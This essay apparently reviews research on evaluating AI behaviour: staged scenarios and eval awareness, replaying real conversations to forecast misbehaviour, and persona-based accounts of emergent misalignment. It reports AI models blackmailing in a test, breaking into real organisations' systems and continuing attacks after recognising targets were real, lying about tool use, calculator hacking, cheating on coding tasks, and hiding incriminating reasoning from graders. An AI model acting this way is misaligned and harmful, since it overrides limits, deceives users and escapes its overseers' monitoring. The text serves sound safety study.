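Summerfield and colleagues think that many invented scenarios are too contrived to reveal much about a model's normal behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns about an affair and its own replacement within a few e-mails, and everyone who might help is unavailable. A model trained on human stories may simply continue this one in the obvious way. They compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't tell us how he behaves off stage.

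Anthropic concedes much of this. Its researchers repeatedly revised the scenario to make blackmail by two Claude models more likely, and they deliberately removed harmless alternatives. They also mention a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because details in a story are usually there for a reason.

In a control version of the experiment, the models still had the sensitive personal information about the affair but faced no replacement and no conflict over goals. None of them blackmailed anyone, so knowing about the affair was not enough to prompt blackmail. But removing the threat also removes the motive from the story, so a model that was acting out a plot would probably not have blackmailed anyone either.

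Opus 4 blackmailed less when it said the situation was a test, but this may not refute the objection that it was only playing a role. A model playing a role should be more willing to blackmail when it thinks the situation is invented, but one that calls the situation an evaluation may have switched roles, from the cornered employee to the candidate who knows what examiners want. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the structure of a dilemma stays the same and the story around it changes. In their example, a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as much as it wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, its behaviour in the shutdown case may show only that models handle contradictory instructions badly.

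One reply to the objection is that a deployed system will also meet situations that look staged. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to rate real conversations as less realistic if they involved harmful requests or unusual circumstances. They also found that both Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model remarked that they were being tested in about 1% of their answers to real harmful requests. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models state in actual use that they are in a simulation. They therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting simulated.

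The reply supports taking such a failure seriously, but a test result alone doesn't predict how often the failure will happen in real use. Suppose the shop's agent hides a recall in 30% of staged conversations in which a manager orders it to. If the agent handles 10,000 real enquiries a month and such an order comes up in one in 5,000, it would get two such orders a month and hide a recall about seven times a year. If the order comes up in one in a million, the agent would hide a recall about once in 28 years. The staged test provides only the 30%, and even that may be wrong if real managers word the order differently.

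### Making simulations harder to recognise

Much of the work on realism uses Petri, a free testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. One LLM, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions. Another LLM judges the transcript.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and gave the scenarios more concrete backgrounds. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' spoken awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took drastic action on their own initiative less often, but apparently because they overlooked opportunities that were now less prominent.

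Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and program code. They tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. So for this model and this kind of cheating, the more recognisable tests seem to have been about as informative as the more realistic ones. The researchers caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it, and the judge could still usually spot the more realistic tests.

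Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the one most like real use. The method raised the realism win rate for all four models, but misbehaviour rose in some and fell in others.

| Tested model | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
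| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The more realistic scenarios were also more gradual and less blatant. GPT-5.5 had mostly misbehaved by taking drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as e-mailing a regulator, and it no longer did this in the new scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work. The revision changed what the test was about as well as how real it looked, so we can't attribute the changes in behaviour to lower awareness alone.

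In coding scenarios, running the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it also raised the win rate, from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. But when Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount of computing on longer audits rather than more realistic messages, they found more serious misbehaviour. A shop that wants to find out what its agent might do wrong could reasonably prefer the longer audits, unless it suspects that the agent behaves well only in tests.

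Adding real prompts and code can't disguise a scenario that is suspicious in itself. Kissane and colleagues tried their method on a story in which a model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. With real prompts and code alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the story raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Researchers can't remove everything that makes such a scenario look like a test, because part of it is the temptation they want to study. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the staging, but only for situations that real users have already brought about.

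### Mistaking real systems for a test

In 2026 some models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test, and found unauthorised access in six runs. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

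By Anthropic's account, all three models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise, but they reacted differently to signs that they were wrong:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.
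- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false but arguably reasonable belief. It also notes that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

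In a separate incident that month, Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the UK institute's own tests and referred to them as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the false belief had caused the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before a key step, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked the model directly about the target.

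With about four additions, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules, but it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So correcting the model's stated view of its situation did not reliably change its behaviour. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", because the clearly invalid arguments they found all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model carry on with its task.

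This makes a false belief a weaker excuse for Mythos 5, at least in the UK incident. It also means that asking the shop's agent whether hiding a recall would harm a customer can't replace watching what it does during a task. But the follow-up runs were also simulations, and the model may have given the added information less weight than it would give the same facts in real use. The researchers left this experiment out of their results for GPT-6 Astra because the model recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

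## Does replaying real conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A shop whose support desk has been open for a year can use OpenAI's Deployment Simulation to test a new agent without inventing customers. The method gives the agent the openings of real conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues compared the method's forecasts with how several new models behaved after release. It predicted the direction of large changes in how common a behaviour was well, but across all the behaviours they tracked, it did no better than assuming that each would stay as common as before.

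### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
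4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions by which an LLM, the grader, will recognise each kind. If it flags 40 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 40 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Fixing the grader's instructions in advance prevents the researchers from redefining harassment later to suit the forecast.

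Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

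The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts.

### Large changes and small ones

OpenAI's usual test consists of "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. The simulation was wrong about sexual content with GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7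 per 100,000 replies although both methods had predicted a fall.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremist content. Neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which counted as wrong. In the other ten comparisons, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. So the simulation did better only for large changes, and the evidence for that comes from few cases.

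The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 5 to 10 like one from 100 to 200. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. With GPT-5.4, extremist content occurred in 4.6 replies per 100,000 and fabricated facts in 322.3, and any method that roughly reproduces this difference will produce a high correlation. From the published rates for GPT-5.4, we can calculate a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

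### Compared with assuming no change

The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's real rates would. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later observed. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.657). With only 20 behaviours, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

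This table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average score depends mostly on the most common behaviours. The simulation predicted lying about tools far better than the old rate did, but it predicted fabricated facts far worse, and these two results nearly cancel out.

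Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed, which makes the old rates a better forecast. The simulation was closer than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defence, but nobody knows before release which rates will change, and selecting the large changes afterwards is bound to make a forecast of no change look bad. A developer could still use the simulation as an early warning. It would have warned OpenAI that lying about tools was about to triple, but it would have missed the rise in calculator hacking.

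The second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than the challenging prompts. It did for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they say this result should not count as confirmatory. With the original forecasts, made before the release, p was 0.135.

### The largest miss

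In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a closer prediction, too low by a factor of 3.2.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This third rate splits the error in two:

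Real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / forecast)

The first factor measures the effect of the simulated environment, because both sides use the same model and the same mix of conversations. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5. The calculator error was 20.7, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (20.7 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses to generate replies, and say they have since fixed this.

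A developer can check for this kind of error before release by having the current model replay its own conversations. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6, while its real rate was 56.0. Multiplying OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0 / 37.6 would have given about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same method would have moved the forecast for sexual content from 92.1 to about 81, further from the real 110.2. Like the correction for simulated customers, this one helps only if the new model has the same error as the old one.

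Developers may also get a better mix of conversations by using only the most recent ones. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may not be the only cause.

### Can the model tell a replay from real use?

A replayed conversation should be hard to recognise as a test, which matters if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

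The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also checked how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating. These results are strong evidence that replayed chats look real to the model. In a plain chat, the model reads the same text in a replay as in real use.

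### Simulated tools

An agent that issues refunds is harder to replay because its next step depends on what its tools return. The shop can't test an unreleased agent by letting it send real refunds, but it could have another LLM simulate the refund system.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 repeated the last stage of tasks that GPT-5.4 had done, while another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. The researchers gave this simulator four aids:

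- the record of the original task, including what the tools had returned
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of responses to earlier tool calls
- read-only access to network services

An LLM judge comparing the real and replayed versions mistook the replay for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without these four aids and in 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

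The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so another judge might find differences that this one missed. Realistic tool responses also don't guarantee the right rate of misbehaviour. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved about as often as it had originally, which is better evidence that the simulated tools were good enough.

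The original conversation logs help less when a new model does something the old one never tried. If a shop's new agent is the first to look up a customer's earlier refunds, the logs won't contain the refund system's response, so the simulator has to infer it from other sources or guess.

Replays of coding work with later models were easier to recognise. The judge mistook the replay for the real version in 42% of pairs in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks replayed with Astra, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the 42.6% more informative than this comparison because several models had produced the original traffic. It also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in replays and real use. Still, the close match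 between real and replayed chats with GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer agents with simulated tools.

### Failures too rare to appear

A rare failure, such as the shop's invented discount codes, may never occur in the replayed sample. If each reply has probability p of containing the failure, and the replies are independent, the chance that n replies contain none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 3 in 100,000, there is still about a 5% chance that 100,000 replies contain no failures. So if the shop finds none in 100,000 replayed turns, the real rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 3,000 failures a day.

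A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million of them:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 9.5%

If a behaviour occurs in about one in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI says that, in its experiments, replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

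Someone also has to notice a failure when it appears in the replayed conversations. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour would very probably appear that often if its rate were at least 0.00286%, which would produce at least about 20 cases on average. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The evidence that it can find them comes from GPT-5.1, which introduced calculator hacking. The audit would have caught this behaviour before release, but the behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

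Developers could replay more of the riskiest conversations and weight the results accordingly, but that won't help if a failure requires something that no old conversation contains.

### New uses and later turns

The replay ends after one reply, so it leaves out the user's reaction. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. The breakdown of GPT-5.4's errors also suggests that this omission has a limited effect. GPT-5.4's own conversations included people's reactions to its earlier replies, but replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead changed the simulated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5.

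But people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. If the shop's new agent is the first that can change a delivery address, the old logs will contain few requests to change one, since customers soon learn not to ask. After release, many customers may ask, including some who want to redirect someone else's parcel. Williams and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that the method works when a model's abilities change this much.

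### Errors the graders share

The check after release uses the same grader as the forecast, so it can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes both times. Suppose the shop's grader catches half of the misleading replies and wrongly flags 20 honest replies in every 100,000. If the old agent misleads customers in 10 replies per 100,000 and the new one in 30, the grader will flag 25 for the old agent and 35 for the new one. A forecast of 35 would look perfect, but the shop would see a 40% rise when misleading replies had tripled.

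OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the grader it uses on coding work, which rates the severity of misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misconduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The grader caught 97.6% of such cases in a set of 21 real transcripts and 69% of cases in a borderline set of 63. To imitate a new kind of misconduct, the researchers then removed each case's category from the grader's instructions. The grader rated fewer than half of the current level-3 cases as level 3, but 95% as at least level 2. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could miss serious misconduct of a new kind.

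To detect many forms of dishonesty, the grader also has to read the model's reasoning. If a new model reveals less of its intentions there, the measured rate of dishonesty can fall both in the simulation and after release even though the model's behaviour hasn't improved.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish these forecasts, but its system cards provide little further evidence of their accuracy. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 card called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. In July, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

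The GPT-5.6 card compares simulations run with the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel out. The comparison forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in disallowed replies about mental health. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty.

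The best later confirmation comes from coding work inside OpenAI. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. But some of the replayed tasks came from people who were already using an early version of Sol, so the prediction wasn't based only on use of the older model.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's attempts at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, and it remained when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. However, OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the grader may have missed more of Astra's misconduct than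 of Sol's.

Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.063% of tasks. But OpenAI also reports a simulated cybersecurity exercise by the UK AI Security Institute in which Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. The replay estimates how often misconduct happens in ordinary coding work, while the exercise put the model in a situation that such work may rarely include, so the two results are compatible.

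### Can outsiders check the forecasts?

OpenAI chose the behaviours, wrote the graders' instructions and compared its forecasts with data that only it can see. It registered the forecasts, which limited its freedom to adjust them afterwards, and it reported that its main hypothesis failed. But nobody outside the company appears to have published a replication using another developer's private conversations.

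Outsiders may also need access to more than conversations. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour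 from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an auditor could tell a common failure from a very rare one but often couldn't estimate failure rates closely. The replays revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to its rate in real use.

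The method was much less accurate for six behaviours closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so they are a poor substitute for long tasks with many tools.

Public conversations also let auditors compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned replies. They compared the resulting ranking for 11 of these models with one from Petri, the testing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be detecting ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than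 a tendency towards rare and serious misconduct.

The paper acknowledges that GPT-5.4, the judge, might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better test.

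## Does learning from human text make AI systems act as people do?

To replay old conversations with a new model, a developer needs both the model and the logs. When either is missing, some researchers use the human text that an AI system learns to imitate to predict how it will act. How well this works depends on how post-training affects the habits the model picked up from people.

### From predicting text to playing a character

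*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, answers this question with a theory about characters. In one of its examples, a model has to continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model writes that David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, it has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The model acquires its personas, including those of fictional robots, in this way.

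In post-training, developers show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust it until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want. According to the theory, this mostly determines what sort of character the Assistant is. The shop's customers would be talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing, and the shop could predict the agent's behaviour from that character's traits.

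Marks and colleagues credit the idea, which predates its name, to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both wrote about it in 2022, and to Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), this earlier view treats a pretrained model as an average over many possible characters. The newer theory focuses on what happens when post-training makes one of those characters the default.

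The theory predicts that an AI system will act like some character in its training text, which may be a person or a fictional AI. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of rogue AIs in stories and thought experiments. It's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this.

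Researchers have also looked for the Assistant inside models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes recording a model's internal activity while it plays various characters, then subtracting the average activity for the other characters from the activity for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting direction in the model's activity already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction makes a model act as if it were no longer an AI assistant. Emotional conversations can cause a similar drift, so a shop that tests its agent only on calm customers may be testing a slightly different character from the one its upset customers will meet.

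*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes, so that the persona and the situation together predict behaviour. But it warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, the shop can't assume that an agent with a good nurse's patience will also have a good nurse's honesty.

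### The theory as a calculation

To apply the theory to a training example, we ask what sort of character would give this reply in this situation. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. This works like a Bayesian update, in which each possible character becomes more or less probable depending on how likely it would be to give that reply.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model starts with a 2% probability that the Assistant is malicious and a 98% probability that it is careful. A malicious programmer would slip a security hole into a piece of code with probability 0.3, and a careful one with probability 0.001. After one example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is:

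(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.006 / 0.00698 ≈ 86%

Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both characters would write it, so the example doesn't distinguish them, and the probability stays at 2%.

The result depends on which characters we include. Suppose we add a careless programmer who has a starting probability of 10% and a 10% chance of writing insecure code, and lower the careful programmer's starting probability to 88%. The same example then makes the Assistant 59% likely to be careless and 36% likely to be malicious. Nobody can determine these starting probabilities from the training text, so the theory usually predicts the direction of a change but not its size.

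### Wrong advice about cars, wrong advice about everything

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an effect that fits the calculation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. Its lead author is a different Wang from the one who led the earlier study of planning conversations. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. When asked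 for ten quick ways to get money, one copy trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice showed no such change.

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Under the theory, a plausible reason is that someone who says you should never see a doctor may be joking, while someone who gets a dose slightly wrong in confident technical language probably isn't. Models trained on the obvious errors did give more satirical or absurd answers.

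An LLM told to be wrong had written the training answers, so the fine-tuned models may have copied that LLM's whole manner. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. They gave the reasoning model o3-mini high scores for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned as well. In its reasoning, it sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Because a score carries far less information than a written answer, this result suggests that the model could already play this character.

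The researchers also found what looks like the character inside GPT-4o. They used a program to break the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. One of them, which they named "toxic persona", is also active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. Because the researchers changed the features directly, these results are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

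Other results fit the theory less well. Applied literally, the calculation raises the probability of malice from 86% to over 99.9% after a second independent example of insecure code, and these models were trained on thousands. But Wang and colleagues cite a study, designed to produce a strong effect in small models, in which misaligned answers reached only about 40%. This doesn't refute the theory, because a malicious character might answer many questions innocently. Still, Marks and colleagues accept that it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only an update of this kind. The effect is also easy to undo, since about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of it.

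The effects of training a model to misbehave also depend on the type of misconduct. A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. So a shop that learns its agent cheats at one thing can't infer which other faults the agent has.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four models to their likely origins among a million web documents. Those origins included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. So training on stories about villains seems not to be enough, and a model may need examples in which the Assistant itself behaves like a villain.

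*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates this explanation. In its experiments, models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, yet some of the characters' habits still spread to the Assistant. For instance, if helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, the Assistant could pick up the habit. The two results may be compatible if an Assistant takes on traits mainly from characters it already resembles, such as friendly human helpers rather than villains. In that case, text about good shop assistants would be a better guide to the shop's agent than text about people in general.

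### Changing what an example implies

If training on insecure code makes an Assistant malicious only because nobody asked for insecure code, adding that request to the training examples should prevent the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Inoculation Prompting*, starting with a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

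They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Models trained with the words "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each example still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but were much less misaligned elsewhere than models trained without those words. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect. The training answers were the same in each case, so the instruction must have changed what the models learned from them.

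Marks and colleagues explain the result in terms of character, since giving a bad answer is no evidence of malice when the instruction asks for one. Tan and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation, in which an instruction that already makes the bad answer likely leaves less error for training to correct, so the model changes less in general. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the instruction has to describe the behaviour. In a follow-up, the researchers first taught a smaller model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked almost as well as mentioning Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" was noticeably weaker than mentioning capitals, and neither explanation accounts for the difference.

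One of the three datasets contained only harmless answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it still caused some misalignment. Tan and colleagues suppose that the model detects ill will in such answers. They may be right, but few people would have predicted from human behaviour that someone with odd taste in music is more likely to be dangerous.

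Inoculation also makes testing harder. Some later instructions could still bring out the broad misalignment in the treated models, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. An agent may pass every test under its supplier's standard instructions but misbehave under the shop's own, so the shop should test it with the instructions it will use.

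### Writing better robots into the training text

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model already trained on text about people and robots. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead varied the pretraining text. They pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion word fragments each. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, which took out about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they supplemented ordinary text with about 1% extra text, made up of artificial articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems faced a temptation and gave in (for one version) or resisted (for the other).

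The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly build in its own. The artificial documents described situations similar to 2,671 of these, but the researchers wrote no matching documents for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

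| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that misbehave | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

This is one of the better tests of the theory, because the researchers chose the text and the theory predicted the direction of each change. Stories of well-behaved AIs had a large effect, even on questions the stories didn't cover, while stories of badly behaved AIs had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others.

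Random choice between two options would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was already close to guessing on average. The 51% is even closer, and may reflect confusion more than malice. Both sets of questions also came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-option format. The 9% and 6% therefore show that the model learned which option a good AI picks, but not that it would pick that option during a long task.

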